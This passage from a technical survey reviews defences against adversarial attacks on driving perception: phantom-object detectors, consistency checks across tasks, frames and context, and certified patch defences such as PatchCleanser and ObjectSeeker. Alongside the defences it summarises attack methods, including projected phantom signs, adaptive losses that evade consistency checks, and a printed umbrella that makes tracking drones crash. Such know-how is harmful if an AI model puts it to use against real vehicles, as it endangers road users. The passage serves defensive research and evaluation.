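The case for checking whether detections are real is stronger for projected objects. *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020) describes attacks on two advanced driver-assistance systems (ADAS), the Mobileye 630 and the one in the Tesla Model X. The Tesla braked for a projected pedestrian, and it stopped in the road when a stop sign appeared for half a second in an advertisement on a screen. These phantoms need no adversarial pattern because detectors learn the shapes and colours of objects, which a good picture reproduces.

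The proposed defence, GhostBusters, is a committee of four small networks that examine each reported sign:

| Network | Input | Sign of a phantom |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The surroundings, with the sign masked out | A place where signs do not stand |
| Surface | The cropped sign in colour | Bricks or leaves showing through |
| Light | The brightness of each pixel | Unusual brightness for a road sign |
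| Depth | The movement of pixels between frames | Sign and background moving as one flat surface |

A fifth network combines the internal features of the other four into one decision. It detected 99.4% of phantoms with no false alarms, compared with 97.6% for a single network trained on the same task. Checking each sign took about 1.2 milliseconds. Without the check, projected signs fooled seven sign detectors in 81.2% to 99.7% of cases.

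GhostBusters missed 0.6% of phantoms with no false alarms, whereas the lane verifier missed 16% of non-adaptive fakes at a false-alarm rate of 1%. But the tasks are very different. GhostBusters learned from real projections, and the genuine signs in its data came from night drives, when a projection stands out most. The training and test images came from the same collections, with phantoms on only nine surfaces. The test set held 5,108 images, so even zero false alarms across all of them could not rule out a true false-alarm rate of about 0.06%.

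The case for the committee is also stronger against adaptive attackers. Someone with a projector controls the picture's colours but has less control over the wall behind it, the headlights shining on the wall, or how the wall appears to move as the car approaches. In the developers' tests with eight white-box attacks, the full committee was on average more than 50% more accurate than any one of its members. An attacker still has some chance of success with a fake road sign, because real signs are nearly flat and give the depth network less information than pedestrians do.

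*EyeDAS* (2022) applies the committee idea to people, animals and vehicles, using images from seven cities. It collects up to five images of an object, 200 milliseconds apart, and decides whether the object is flat or solid, usually after the second image. About 95% of its 2,000 objects were solid, and the other 5% were flat objects from billboards. This mix is closer to ordinary driving than an equal split, but it leaves only about 100 flat objects for measuring how often the system mistakes a flat object for a solid one.

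*VOGUES*, by Muller, Man and colleagues, describes a different check, which uses pose estimation to find an object's parts and compares them with what the detector and tracker report. If an adversarial patch makes the detector report a person where there is none, the expected body parts should be missing. A projected photograph of a person shows all of them, so this check complements a committee that looks for flat pictures but cannot replace it.

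### Phantoms without a projector

Newer attacks avoid some of the clues that GhostBusters uses. *PHANTOM* (2025) describes flat designs that use perspective to look like objects from an approaching car's viewpoint, and that emit no light. In simulation, they succeeded every time at 7 to 8 metres in sunny and cloudy weather, and in 50% to 100% of cases at 4 to 7 metres in the evening and at night. *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* (2025) describes posters that look like ordinary road surface but make 3D object detectors report vehicles or other obstacles. The light network would have little evidence to use in either case. Depth should still help, since both designs lie flat, but a car at 30 mph covers 7 metres in about half a second, which leaves very little time for a check that needs several frames.

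LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses, provides a more direct test of whether an object is solid. A real object blocks the laser and leaves an empty region behind it, like a shadow. *Shadow-Catcher* (2020) checks this region for every object that a 3D detector reports. If the laser has measured points there, the object is probably a ghost that an attacker created by sending false signals to the sensor. Most of the ghosts it missed were in areas where the LiDAR had few or no points anyway. Its false alarms came from real objects with larger objects behind them, because points from the larger objects appeared inside the shadow.

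*MirrorGuard* (2026) deals with boards that reflect genuine laser pulses so that a phantom obstacle appears behind them. The defence has to remove the points that form the phantom and keep all direct measurements, including the glint from the board. This is stricter than classifying whole objects, because the board is a real obstacle and a car that deleted it along with the phantom could drive into it. The method covers only boards that are large and bright enough, and only phantoms that are within a limited distance behind the board and visible in several consecutive scans.

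## The case for checking an output against other tasks, frames and context

Lane verification and the committees for phantom signs classify one reported object at a time. A defender can also check whether several outputs for the same scene agree. A pedestrian crossing in front of a car should appear as a box from the object detector, a mask of about the same size from a segmentation model, and a nearby surface in a depth map. Over the next second, the box should move at walking pace. An attacker who falsifies only one of these outputs makes it conflict with the others, so a successful attack has to falsify all of them consistently.

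These are prediction-consistency checks, but the predictions come from different tasks, regions or frames, not from altered copies of one image.

### Matching boxes to masks

Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, compare an object detector with an instance segmentation model, which outlines each object with a mask and labels it. A box and a mask match if they have the same label and their IoU exceeds a threshold, such as 0.5. If the detector reports N_det objects, the segmentation model reports N_seg, and M of them match, the scores are:

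$$C_{det} = \frac{M}{N_{det}}, \qquad C_{seg} = \frac{M}{N_{seg}}, \qquad C = \frac{2\,C_{det}\,C_{seg}}{C_{det}+C_{seg}} = \frac{2M}{N_{det}+N_{seg}}$$

With 10 boxes, 8 masks and 6 matches, C_det is 0.6, C_seg is 0.75 and C is 12/18, or 0.67. C is the harmonic mean of C_det and C_seg, so it is low if either of them is low. If an attack made the detector report 100 boxes and all 8 masks were still matched, C_seg would be 1 but C would be only 0.15. The check flags an image when C falls below a threshold.

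Chen and colleagues tested all 30 pairings of six detectors and five segmentation models on 1,000 images from the dashcam dataset BDD100K. They attacked one model at a time, using 40 steps of projected gradient descent with a perturbation limit of 16/255, twice the usual one. Every pair had an AUC above 0.85, most were above 0.95, and the best reached 0.999. The check needs no attacked images for training, and one of the best pairs ran at 20 frames a second.

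### Why similar models made the best pairs

The best pairs of models had the same type of backbone, the part of the network that extracts features from the image. One might expect two very different models to make a better pair, because an attack on one would leave the other intact. An attack on the detector Faster R-CNN reduced its mAP from 30.2 to 0.18 and also reduced the mAP of the segmentation model Mask R-CNN, which has the same backbone, from 19.8 to 1.5.

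Both models failed, but Faster R-CNN produced far more false detections than Mask R-CNN, especially of riders and motorcycles, so few boxes matched a mask. On genuine images, similar models also agreed more often than dissimilar ones, which widened the gap in agreement between genuine and attacked images. Mask2Former, a segmentation model with a different backbone, produced many false detections even on genuine images, which made pairing it with Faster R-CNN less effective.

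The advantage of similar models probably depends on what the attacker wants. These attacks only raised a model's loss, which produced many uncontrolled errors. An attacker who wants both models to make the same specific error might find that easier if the models extract similar features. Chen and colleagues suggest that separate backbones may be more secure than one shared by all tasks.

### An adaptive attack on both models

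A simple way to attack both models is to maximise the sum of their losses. Chen and colleagues tried this joint attack, then designed an adaptive attack that also rewards agreement:

$$L_{total} = \beta\,L_{con} + (1-\beta)(L_{det}+L_{seg})$$

L_con is the cosine similarity between the two models' candidate objects before non-maximum suppression, and β sets how much weight the attacker gives to agreement relative to damage.

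| Attack | Detector mAP | Segmentation mAP | Average C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8 | 19.8 | 0.91 |
| Detector only | 0.04 | 7.1 | 0.10 |
| Segmentation only | 18.2 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Both | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Both, with agreement rewarded | 1.2 | 2.7 | 0.52 |

The adaptive attack raised C from 0.10 to 0.52, well below the 0.91 of genuine images. Detection became harder as β increased, but the AUC was still 0.95 at β = 0.995. This is good evidence that making two models wrong in the same way is harder than simply making both wrong.

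The test is weaker evidence that the check would stop a determined attacker. The similarity of raw candidates is only a rough substitute for C, which counts matches among the final objects, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a better loss function is possible. Judging by the accuracy figures, the test used RetinaNet with a transformer backbone and Mask R-CNN with a convolutional one, so it did not cover the best pairs. The attack also still destroyed nearly all correct detections, which is far more damage than most attackers need.

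### One missing pedestrian

Suppose both models find the same ten objects and an attacker removes one pedestrian from the detector's output. Nine boxes then match nine of the ten masks, so C is 18/19, or about 0.95. This value is calculated from the formula, and Chen and colleagues do not report it. It is higher than the average for genuine images in the table, so a threshold low enough to accept most genuine images would also accept the attacked image.

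More generally, if k of n objects vanish from one model's output, C is 2(n − k)/(2n − k). Chen and colleagues give 0.75 as an example of a threshold high enough to cause false alarms. Even at that threshold, an attacker could hide four of the ten objects without triggering the check.

The defender could instead flag each mask that has no matching box. But an average C of 0.91 implies that roughly 9% of boxes and masks on genuine images have no match, so on a busy street this would cause false alarms in many frames. Counting only large, nearby objects, or waiting for a mismatch to last several frames, might make false alarms rare enough for the check to be useful. Chen and colleagues did not test either option.

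A single missing object matters more in a sparse scene. With two objects, hiding one lowers C to 0.67. In a road test, Chen and colleagues drove a vehicle towards a printed stop sign with an adversarial pattern, starting 50 metres away. The pattern fooled the detector at 25 and 20 metres, but the segmentation model still found the sign, so the check logged an attack. The pattern targeted only the detector, so this was not an adaptive test.

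### Edges in the image, the depth map and the segmentation

The outline of a parked car should appear in the photograph, the depth map and a segmentation that labels every pixel. Klingner, Ravi Kumar and colleagues compare these outlines in *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations in Multi-Task Perception* (2022). In their network, one encoder extracts features from the image, and two decoders produce the depth map and the segmentation.

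The check first finds edges in the photograph, the depth map and the segmentation. In the photograph and the depth map, an edge is a change in value between neighbouring pixels, and in the segmentation it is a change of class. The check then compares the edges in each pair using structural similarity (SSIM), a standard measure of how alike two images are in small windows. The defender uses genuine images to set a threshold for each pair, and the check flags an image if at least two of the three similarities are below their thresholds. During training, an extra loss term rewards matching edges to raise the similarity for genuine images.

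The table gives detection rates at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The strengths appear to be measured in brightness steps out of 255. KITTI and Cityscapes are collections of driving images.

| Perturbation | Strength 2 | Strength 4 | Strength 8 | Strength 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, KITTI | 5% | 31% | 71% | 96% |
| Orthogonal-PGD, KITTI | 9% | 26% | 62% | 99% |
| Random noise, KITTI | 12% | 49% | 96% | 100% |
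| PGD, Cityscapes | 37% | 85% | 100% | 100% |
| Random noise, Cityscapes | 49% | 99% | 100% | 100% |

Klingner and colleagues made their design choices on KITTI and then ran the check unchanged on Cityscapes, where it did better, so the results don't come from tuning to one dataset. The check is weakest against small perturbations. PGD at a strength of 4 or less could badly degrade the network's output and often escape detection. Klingner and colleagues propose using adversarial training against small perturbations and the check against larger ones.

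Random noise set off the check at least as often as PGD at nearly every strength. The check therefore detects disturbed outputs in general, and a noisy camera could trigger it without any attacker. Such an alarm would still be useful if the noise had made the outputs unreliable.

The second task also added little to detection, and most of the benefit came from comparing an output with the image. On Cityscapes, the full check caught 75% of single-step (FGSM) attacks on average across six attack strengths, and a version that compared only the depth map with the image caught 73%.

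To test an adaptive attack, Klingner and colleagues made the attacker minimise the edge mismatch while maximising both tasks' losses. Detection hardly changed, and at a strength of 8 on KITTI the check caught 74% of attacks without this extra aim and 77% with it. They conclude that causing high damage conflicts with keeping the edges matched. But the check takes its segmentation edges from hard class labels, which provide no useful gradient, so the attacker had to optimise a smooth substitute. That substitute may have guided the search poorly, which could also explain the result.

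Comparing the outputs with the photograph makes a coherent attack harder. Even if the attacker made the depth map and the segmentation agree perfectly, both would still have to match the visible edges of the real scene, which a faint perturbation cannot move much. Averaging over the whole image is again a weakness, because a distant pedestrian accounts for few of the edges. Klingner and colleagues concede that the check may miss local perturbations and suggest applying it separately to parts of the image.

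### Overlapping crops of one image

A segmentation model uses a pixel's surroundings to choose its label. On a genuine image, the model should still label a road pixel "road" when given only part of the scene. In *Characterizing Adversarial Examples Based on Spatial Consistency Information for Semantic Segmentation*, Xiao, Deng and colleagues (2018) found that the labels an attack produces are much less stable when the surroundings change.

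Their check picks two random, overlapping crops of 512 × 512 pixels, segments each one separately, and compares the labels in the shared area. It scores the comparison by mean IoU, the overlap between the two sets of labels averaged over classes. The check repeats this for up to 50 pairs of crops and averages the scores, and a low average indicates an attack.

Xiao and colleagues used two attacks, DAG and Houdini, to replace the segmentation of a street with a picture of Hello Kitty or a single colour. Comparing one pair of crops detected Houdini with an AUC between 0.92 and 0.97, and comparing five pairs raised the AUC to 1.00. Comparing the image with a blurred copy worked about as well until the attacker included the blur in the optimisation. The AUC of the blur check then fell to 0 in some cases, because the attacked images were more consistent than the genuine ones.

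To evade the check on random crops, the adaptive attacker optimised the perturbation on the full image and up to 50 random crops, but the detection AUC stayed close to 1.00. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to the number of possible crops, because the defender draws new ones that the attacker cannot predict. A 512-pixel crop can start at about 790,000 positions in a 2,048 × 1,024 pixel Cityscapes image.

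That number overstates the difficulty, since crops that start a few pixels apart are almost identical. An attacker could also optimise for average success over many random crops, much as Brown and colleagues did with random positions for their printed patch. Turning an entire street into a cartoon is also an extreme target, and making one car disappear might require a perturbation that depends less on distant surroundings.

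Xiao and colleagues also found that their attacks rarely transferred between segmentation models, even when the models differed only in their random starting weights. This helps a defender who compares the outputs of two models, because an attack designed for one is unlikely to produce the same false scene in the other, but it gives no protection against an attacker who optimises for both.

### Objects that do not fit their surroundings

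A stop sign usually stands near a junction, with a stop line or crossing close by. If an attack changes its label to "speed limit", the new label may not fit the scene. *Connecting the Dots* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) proposes a check called SCEME that learns such relationships.

SCEME works with Faster R-CNN, which proposes regions that might contain objects and then classifies them. SCEME links every region to every other region and to the whole scene. A recurrent network passes information along these links to update each region's features, and its gates control how much of this information is used to update each region. SCEME combines the features and gate values into a context profile, which reflects the region's relationships with other regions on the same object, other objects, the background, and the whole scene.

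For each class, Li and colleagues trained an autoencoder on the profiles of genuine objects. When the detector labels a region "speed limit", SCEME passes the region's profile to the speed-limit autoencoder. If the region actually contains a stop sign, the autoencoder should reconstruct its profile badly, and a large reconstruction error triggers the alarm.

The table gives the AUC on COCO photographs. The stickers were simulated. Feature squeezing is Xu and colleagues' method, adapted to regions.

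| Attack | Feature squeezing | SCEME, region features only | Full SCEME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint change, relabelling | 0.681 | 0.901 | 0.959 |
| Faint change, hiding | 0.682 | 0.976 | 0.984 |
| Faint change, creating | 0.578 | 0.810 | 0.886 |
| Sticker, relabelling | 0.699 | 0.972 | 0.989 |
| Sticker, hiding | 0.687 | 0.954 | 0.968 |
| Sticker, creating | 0.540 | 0.971 | 0.989 |

SCEME can detect hidden objects because the first stage of Faster R-CNN still proposes a region for them in more than 99% of cases. A separate autoencoder for "background" then flags the region as unlike background. This depends on the attacker leaving the first stage alone. Detectors such as YOLO have no such stage, so SCEME does not work with them.

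On 1,000 stop signs that an attack had relabelled, SCEME caught 54% at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, 74% at 1% and 89% at 5%. These are strong results at low false-alarm rates, but the rates are per region, and one image contains many regions. Using the region features alone caught 33% at the 0.1% rate, so explicit context helped most at the strictest threshold.

Li and colleagues did not test SCEME against an attacker who knew about it. Each attack changed only one object, so the rest of the scene remained reliable evidence. An attacker who can alter several objects could try to create a false scene whose parts agree, and researchers have since published attacks designed to evade context checks. A check that learns what normally occurs together also has less basis for judging unusual but genuine scenes, such as a real stop sign in an odd place.

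### Checking whether an object moves like its label

Cars and pedestrians differ in how they move as well as how they look. *That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023) presents PercepGuard, which uses the difference in movement to check for relabelling attacks. An object tracker links an object's boxes across frames into a track, with each box described by its centre coordinates, height and width. A recurrent network, which processes a sequence one item at a time, classifies the track without using any pixels. PercepGuard raises an alarm if this class differs from the detector's label.

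The network needs about five frames, which Man and colleagues put at 0.17 seconds for a camera running at 30 frames a second. However, their videos ran at five frames a second, so five frames covered a full second of motion. Objects move much less in 0.17 seconds, and the network's accuracy at 30 frames a second remains unknown.

In the main test, a patch made one car's detector label another car as a person. An adaptive attacker also tried to make the track resemble a person's by changing the boxes, for example by making them tall and narrow. If the two cars are moving at the same speed, the box stays near the centre of the image, much like that of a pedestrian in front of a stationary car. To close this gap, Man and colleagues gave the network the detecting car's speed and the object's relative speed, since a person cannot stay at a fixed distance ahead of a car travelling at 40 mph.

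The table gives detection rates. The patch was 60 × 60 pixels in a 416 × 416 image. BDD100K is real footage and Carla is a driving simulator.

| Attack | Data | Speeds used | Attacks detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, ignores the check | BDD100K | No | 100% |
| Patch, adaptive | BDD100K | No | 85.67% |
| Patch, adaptive | Carla | Yes | 99.35% |
| Patch and false LiDAR data, adaptive | Carla | Yes | 97.88% |
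| Patch and false speed-sensor data, adaptive | Carla | Yes | 85.26% |
| Patch and both kinds of false data, adaptive | Carla | Yes | 72.74% |
| Projection over more than half the image, adaptive | BDD100K | No | 42.35% |
| Projection over more than half the image, adaptive | Carla | Yes | 96.91% |

The false-alarm rate was 5% on BDD100K and about 8% on Carla. Man and colleagues say the speeds caused the improvement from 86% to 99%, but the two figures come from different datasets, so part of the difference could have another cause. The results with false sensor data are clearer because they all come from Carla. Falsifying the car's own speed reduced detection much more than falsifying the LiDAR data. The network can partly infer relative speed from changes in box size, but the images contain much less information about the car's own speed.

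Man and colleagues also mounted a 40-inch screen on the back of a pickup truck, used a projector in other runs, and filmed from a car behind. PercepGuard detected 43 of 45 attacks. The two it missed showed pictures of people while both vehicles were moving at 2 mph, a plausible walking speed.

PercepGuard can use motion to distinguish only between classes that move differently. Stop signs and speed-limit signs are both stationary, so a stop sign's track would not reveal that an attack had relabelled it as a speed-limit sign. PercepGuard also has no track to check if an attack keeps an object from being detected from the first frame onward.

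PercepGuard did less well in an outside test. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023) reports an F1 score of 0.781 in a test with 147 attacked sequences. A detection rate of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 5% would give a score of about 0.97 if half the sequences were attacked. The mix of sequences affects the score, but such a large gap suggests that performance depends heavily on the test data.

### Attacks with plausible motion

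An attacker can keep the correct label and move the box slightly. *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes small shifts that mislead the software predicting where another vehicle will go. PercepGuard was not designed for this attack, in which the shifted track still resembles a car's, and it flagged only 4 of 400 attacked scenes. The result shows how much false motion a track can contain while still looking normal for its class.

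*FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that uses a pattern printed on an umbrella to make a tracking drone's bounding box shrink around its target. The drone responds as if the target were moving away and flies closer, until it crashes or someone can catch it with a net gun. The attack worked against three commercial drones. Its optimisation also explicitly aims to keep the false boxes coherent across space and time, to evade checks such as PercepGuard. A physical attack can therefore produce coherent false outputs, at least when the false output is a gradual change in one object's size.

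### Later checks across frames and cameras

VOGUES checks for an object's expected parts and also tests how those parts move over time. Muller and colleagues report an average detection rate of 96.78% and a false-alarm rate of 3.29%. Adaptive attacks needed perturbations 30 times stronger than those in earlier attacks on trackers. Unlike PercepGuard, VOGUES uses a separate pose-estimation model, so an attacker has to fool that model too.

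A language model can also compare frames. *Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving Agents to Mitigate Perception Attacks* (2024) describes HUDSON, which gives a language model seven frames of perception output. In one case study, a stop sign became a speed-limit sign in the fourth frame, and the model detected the change and slowed the car. This example is limited evidence because the first three frames were correct, and a sticker that fooled the detector from the moment the sign came into view would produce no such change. *PhySense*, by Yu, Li and colleagues, also combines several kinds of reasoning to detect relabelled objects, with an emphasis on running in real time.

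*AD$^2$* (2026) extends the comparison to cars with several cameras whose views overlap. It trains a classifier to recognise inconsistencies between the views and between successive frames. If one camera is attacked, its images should conflict with neighbouring cameras' images of the same part of the road. The classifier works on the camera images, not on the perception model's predictions, so it can raise an alarm even when the attack does not change the model's output.

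## The case for defences with a proof

Many of the checks described so far, such as LGS and Segment and Complete, failed once someone designed an attack for them. Good results against known attacks don't rule out a better attack.

A certified defence comes with a proof that covers every attack within a stated threat model, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, see such proofs as a way to end the arms race between attackers and defenders. For a genuine image x with the correct label y, the defended model D has to satisfy:

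$$D(x') = y \quad \text{for every } x' \in A(x)$$

Here A(x) is the set of all images the attacker could make from x, for example by putting any pattern in any 32 × 32 square. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which the defender can prove this. Accuracy under any attack in the set cannot fall below certified accuracy.

The proof uses the genuine image and its correct label, so engineers can run it on a test set but not on a frame from the road. Certified accuracy therefore estimates how often the guarantee would hold in use, if road images resemble the test images. *MRCert* (2026) tries to certify images after the model is deployed, when they may already contain a patch.

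### Why one masked copy is always clean

Suppose an image is a strip of six pixels and the attacker controls two neighbouring ones. The defender makes three copies of the image and hides part of each. Mask A hides pixels 1–3, mask B hides pixels 3–5, and mask C hides pixels 4–6.

| Pixels under the patch | Masks that hide the whole patch |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | A |
| 2–3 | A |
| 3–4 | B |
| 4–5 | B and C |
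| 5–6 | C |

At least one mask covers the patch wherever the attacker puts it. Applying that mask to the attacked image gives the same result as applying it to the genuine image, so the attacker cannot influence the model's prediction on the masked image.

For a patch of width p and masks spaced s pixels apart, each mask needs a width of at least:

$$m = p + s - 1$$

A patch that sticks out past the right edge of one mask starts at least m − p + 1 = s pixels after that mask starts, and the next mask starts exactly s pixels after the first mask does. The same rule applies to height and width separately. For a 224 × 224 pixel image and a 32 × 32 pixel patch (about 2% of the image), six mask positions in each direction are enough. This gives 36 masks of 64 × 64 pixels, each hiding about 8% of the image.

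### Minority Reports: certified detection

The simplest form of the defence in *Minority Reports Defense* (McCoyd, Park and colleagues, 2020) classifies every masked copy and raises an alarm if the labels disagree. Suppose the strip shows a dog and, without an attack, the classifier labels all three masked copies "dog". If the attacker puts a patch on pixels 5–6, the copy with mask C is still labelled "dog". If the patch changes the label of either of the other copies to "cat", the disagreement triggers the alarm. If it changes neither, the defence outputs "dog", which is correct. The guarantee that the output is either the correct label or an alarm is called certified detection.

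The published version tolerates some mistakes by the classifier. To defend against 5 × 5 patches on handwritten digits of 28 × 28 pixels, it slides a 7 × 7 grey square across the image one pixel at a time and classifies all 484 copies. The square is two pixels wider than the patch, so a 3 × 3 block of positions hides the patch completely. Each 3 × 3 block of predictions votes for a class if its average confidence in that class, ignoring the lowest value, reaches a threshold, and otherwise abstains. Votes for two different classes trigger the alarm. The defence certifies an image if every block votes for the correct class when there is no attack.

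This proof has a gap at the edges of the image. The grey square stays inside the image, so only one of its 484 positions completely hides a patch in a corner. An attacker who controlled the other predictions could then prevent any block from voting for the correct class. Letting the square extend two pixels past the border would close the gap. The simple rule that all copies must agree does not have this problem.

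Lowering the threshold certifies more images but also causes more false alarms, which McCoyd and colleagues count as errors on genuine images. The table gives their results for CIFAR-10 with 5 × 5 pixel patches, which cover 2.4% of the image.

| Threshold | Accuracy on genuine images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 78.8% | 77.6% |
| Medium | 90.6% | 62.1% |
| High | 92.4% | 43.8% |

An earlier certified defence, which computed bounds on the activity of every neuron, reached 47.8% on genuine images and certified 30.3%.

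### PatchCleanser: certified recovery

An attacker who cannot cause a wrong label may still trigger an alarm on every frame. A car with no driver to take over would then have no usable prediction. PatchCleanser instead provides certified recovery, meaning it outputs the correct label without ever abstaining.

PatchCleanser starts with the same masked copies. If they all get the same label, it returns that label. Otherwise, it takes each copy whose label differs from the majority, adds every mask in turn as a second mask, and classifies the results. If all of these predictions match the copy's original label, PatchCleanser returns that label. If no such copy passes this test, it returns the majority label.

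The grid shows the predictions for the strip when a patch on pixels 5–6 turns "dog" into "cat". Where the row and column have the same letter, the image has only one mask.

| First mask | Second mask A | Second mask B | Second mask C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | cat | cat | dog |
| B | cat | cat | dog |
| C | dog | dog | dog |

With one mask, the predictions are cat, cat and dog, so the majority label is wrong. PatchCleanser checks mask C's row, where every prediction is "dog", and returns "dog". If the patch were on pixels 4–5, masks B and C would both hide it and the majority label would be "dog". Mask A would give "cat", but its row would be cat, dog, dog, so PatchCleanser would reject "cat" and return the majority label.

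The proof requires the classifier to label the genuine image correctly under every pair of masks. With 36 masks, that means checking 666 different views, counting those with a single mask. If all are correct, PatchCleanser cannot return a wrong label in any of three ways:

- The single-mask copies cannot all agree on a wrong label, because one of them hides the patch and gives the correct label.
- A disagreeing copy with a wrong label cannot pass the second round, because one of the second masks hides the patch and brings back the correct label.
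- PatchCleanser cannot fall back on a wrong majority, because the copy that hides the patch would then be a disagreeing copy with the correct label, and its whole row would be correct.

### Accuracy and running cost

Before PatchCleanser, most certified classifiers limited the receptive field, the part of the image that can affect one internal feature. In an ordinary ResNet-50, the receptive field is 483 × 483 pixels, so a small patch can corrupt most features of a typical image. PatchGuard, a 2020 defence, uses small receptive fields to limit how many features a patch can reach, and masks suspicious features before combining the rest. *Short*, a 2023 survey of certified patch defences by Xiang, Sitawarin and colleagues, explains that small receptive fields also give each feature less useful information, which lowers accuracy on genuine images.

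The table compares PatchCleanser, using a vision transformer, with the better of two PatchGuard versions on each dataset. Every result is for one square patch that can be anywhere in the image.

| Defence | Images | Patch size | Accuracy on genuine images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCleanser | ImageNet | 1% | 84.1% | 66.4% |
| PatchCleanser | ImageNet | 2% | 83.9% | 62.1% |
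| PatchCleanser | ImageNet | 3% | 83.8% | 59.0% |
| PatchGuard | ImageNet | 2% | 54.6% | 26.0% |
| PatchCleanser | CIFAR-10 | 2.4% | 98.7% | 89.1% |
| PatchGuard | CIFAR-10 | 2.4% | 84.6% | 57.7% |

The undefended transformer scored 84.8% on ImageNet, so PatchCleanser lowers accuracy by about one percentage point when there is no attack. It certifies more ImageNet images against 2% patches than PatchGuard classifies correctly without an attack. Part of this advantage comes from the newer classifier, but unlike PatchGuard, PatchCleanser works with any classifier.

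PatchCleanser is much slower. With 36 masks, it took 672 milliseconds per image on one graphics processor, long enough for a camera running at 20 frames a second to capture about 13 frames. Using fewer masks cut this to 79 milliseconds but lowered certified accuracy to 44.3%, because each mask had to be larger and hid more of the object. The PatchGuard version in the ImageNet row took 44 milliseconds. PatchCURE, a later defence, is designed to improve certified robustness, ordinary accuracy and computational efficiency together.

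Certified detection requires less of the classifier, which has to be correct only under each mask on its own. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal re-implemented Minority Reports with PatchCleanser's masks and certified up to 74.3% of ImageNet images against a 2% patch. But the settings with the highest certified accuracy raise more false alarms. When Minority Reports and PatchCleanser each had about 84% accuracy on genuine images, each certified about 60%, and PatchCleanser also recovered the label. Xiang, Sitawarin and colleagues found three later papers on certified detection that did not count false alarms as errors on genuine images, which overstates accuracy on those images.

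### DetectorGuard: an object or an alarm

An object detector outputs many boxes, so a proof about a single label is not enough. *DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) defends against attacks that hide objects by running a robust classifier alongside an ordinary detector. The classifier slides over the image and produces an objectness map, which marks where it finds an object of any class. DetectorGuard then compares the map with the detector's boxes.

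| Detector reports a box | Map shows an object | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Accept the box |
| No | Yes | Raise an alarm |
| Yes | No | Accept the box |

DetectorGuard is a prediction-consistency check with a proof for one direction of disagreement. The rule in the last row prevents false alarms when the weaker classifier overlooks a real object, but it also makes DetectorGuard accept phantom objects.

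The classifier uses receptive fields of 33 × 33 pixels, spaced 8 pixels apart. A patch of width p can affect at most ⌈(p + r − 1)/s⌉ features along each axis, where r is the width of the field and s is the spacing. For a 32-pixel patch this is 8, so the patch can affect at most 64 of the 2,304 features in a 416 × 416 image. DetectorGuard sets negative evidence to zero, so an attacker can at most erase the evidence in those features. If the remaining evidence is enough to form a cluster on the map wherever the patch is placed, DetectorGuard either detects part of the object or raises an alarm.

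On the PASCAL VOC photographs, DetectorGuard added only 0.2 milliseconds per image to YOLOv4's 54.0 when run on two graphics processors. On one processor, the total time roughly doubles. But DetectorGuard certified only 24.6% of objects against patches far from the object and 7.5% against patches on it.

### ObjectSeeker: finding the object in half an image

*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) applies masking to object detection and recovers hidden objects without raising an alarm. It divides the image with 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines. For each line, it hides one side, runs an ordinary detector on the other, and then swaps the sides. Any line that does not cross the adversarial patch gives one view without the patch. The defender needs to know the patch's size and shape to certify the defence, but not to run it.

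The 120 masked views produce many duplicate boxes. ObjectSeeker removes a box from a masked view if a box from the full image with the same label covers more than 60% of it. It then merges the remaining boxes that overlap. An attacker could try to exploit this step by creating a false box that removes the correct one. The proof limits what the attacker gains:

$$\frac{|b \cap g|}{|g|} > \frac{\tau\,|m| - |m \setminus g|}{|g|}$$

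Here g is the true object, m is the box from a clean masked view, b is the box that removed m, and τ is the 60% threshold. The bars denote area, and m \ g is the part of m outside the object. If m lies inside the object and covers half of it, the right side is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Any box that removes m must therefore cover more than 30% of the object, so the object does not disappear.

The table gives certified recall, the share of all labelled objects that a defence certifies, for one patch covering 1% of the image. Both defences used the YOLOR detector, set to find 80% of the objects in VOC and 60% of those in COCO when there was no attack.

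| Position of the patch | DetectorGuard, VOC | ObjectSeeker, VOC | DetectorGuard, COCO | ObjectSeeker, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far from the object | 32.7% | 58.9% | 13.7% | 41.5% |
| Close to the object | 25.1% | 46.7% | 8.0% | 28.8% |
| On the object | 12.0% | 18.0% | 3.0% | 15.5% |

Unlike DetectorGuard, ObjectSeeker also certifies the label. Its average precision was within 1.4 points of the undefended detector's. The guarantee covers fewer than one object in five in the bottom row, which is the most relevant row for a person wearing a printed patch.

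The guarantee is also weaker than the usual standard for a correct detection. These results require only that a box with the correct label overlaps some part of the object. A box that overlaps only a sliver of the object would count, as would a box covering the whole frame. For patches far from the object, Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues also certified boxes with an IoU above 0.5, for about 50% of objects in VOC and 40% in COCO.

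ObjectSeeker runs the detector 121 times per image. With eight graphics processors and other optimisations, its developers reduced the delay to 40 milliseconds, fast enough for 25 frames a second. A car would need far more computing power to run ObjectSeeker than to run an undefended detector.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) replaces PatchCleanser's two rounds of masking with one. It arranges the masks so that any possible patch is hidden by k of them, and reports certified accuracy up to 13.4 points higher than PatchCleanser's. The number of predictions grows in proportion to the number of masks, not to its square, but hiding each patch several times takes more masks. By the paper's formula, hiding every 32 × 32 patch four times with 64 × 64 masks takes 196 masks. PatchCleanser needs only 36 predictions when they all agree, and at most 666 when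 they do not.

CertMask's decision rule is also open to doubt. If the predictions disagree and one class appears exactly k times, CertMask returns that class. Otherwise it returns the majority. Covering the patch k times guarantees at least k correct predictions, but not exactly k. If k is 4 and five masked copies give the correct label while the other 191 give the attacker's, the rule returns the attacker's label. The covering argument does not rule this out, so the improvement in certified accuracy needs an independent check.

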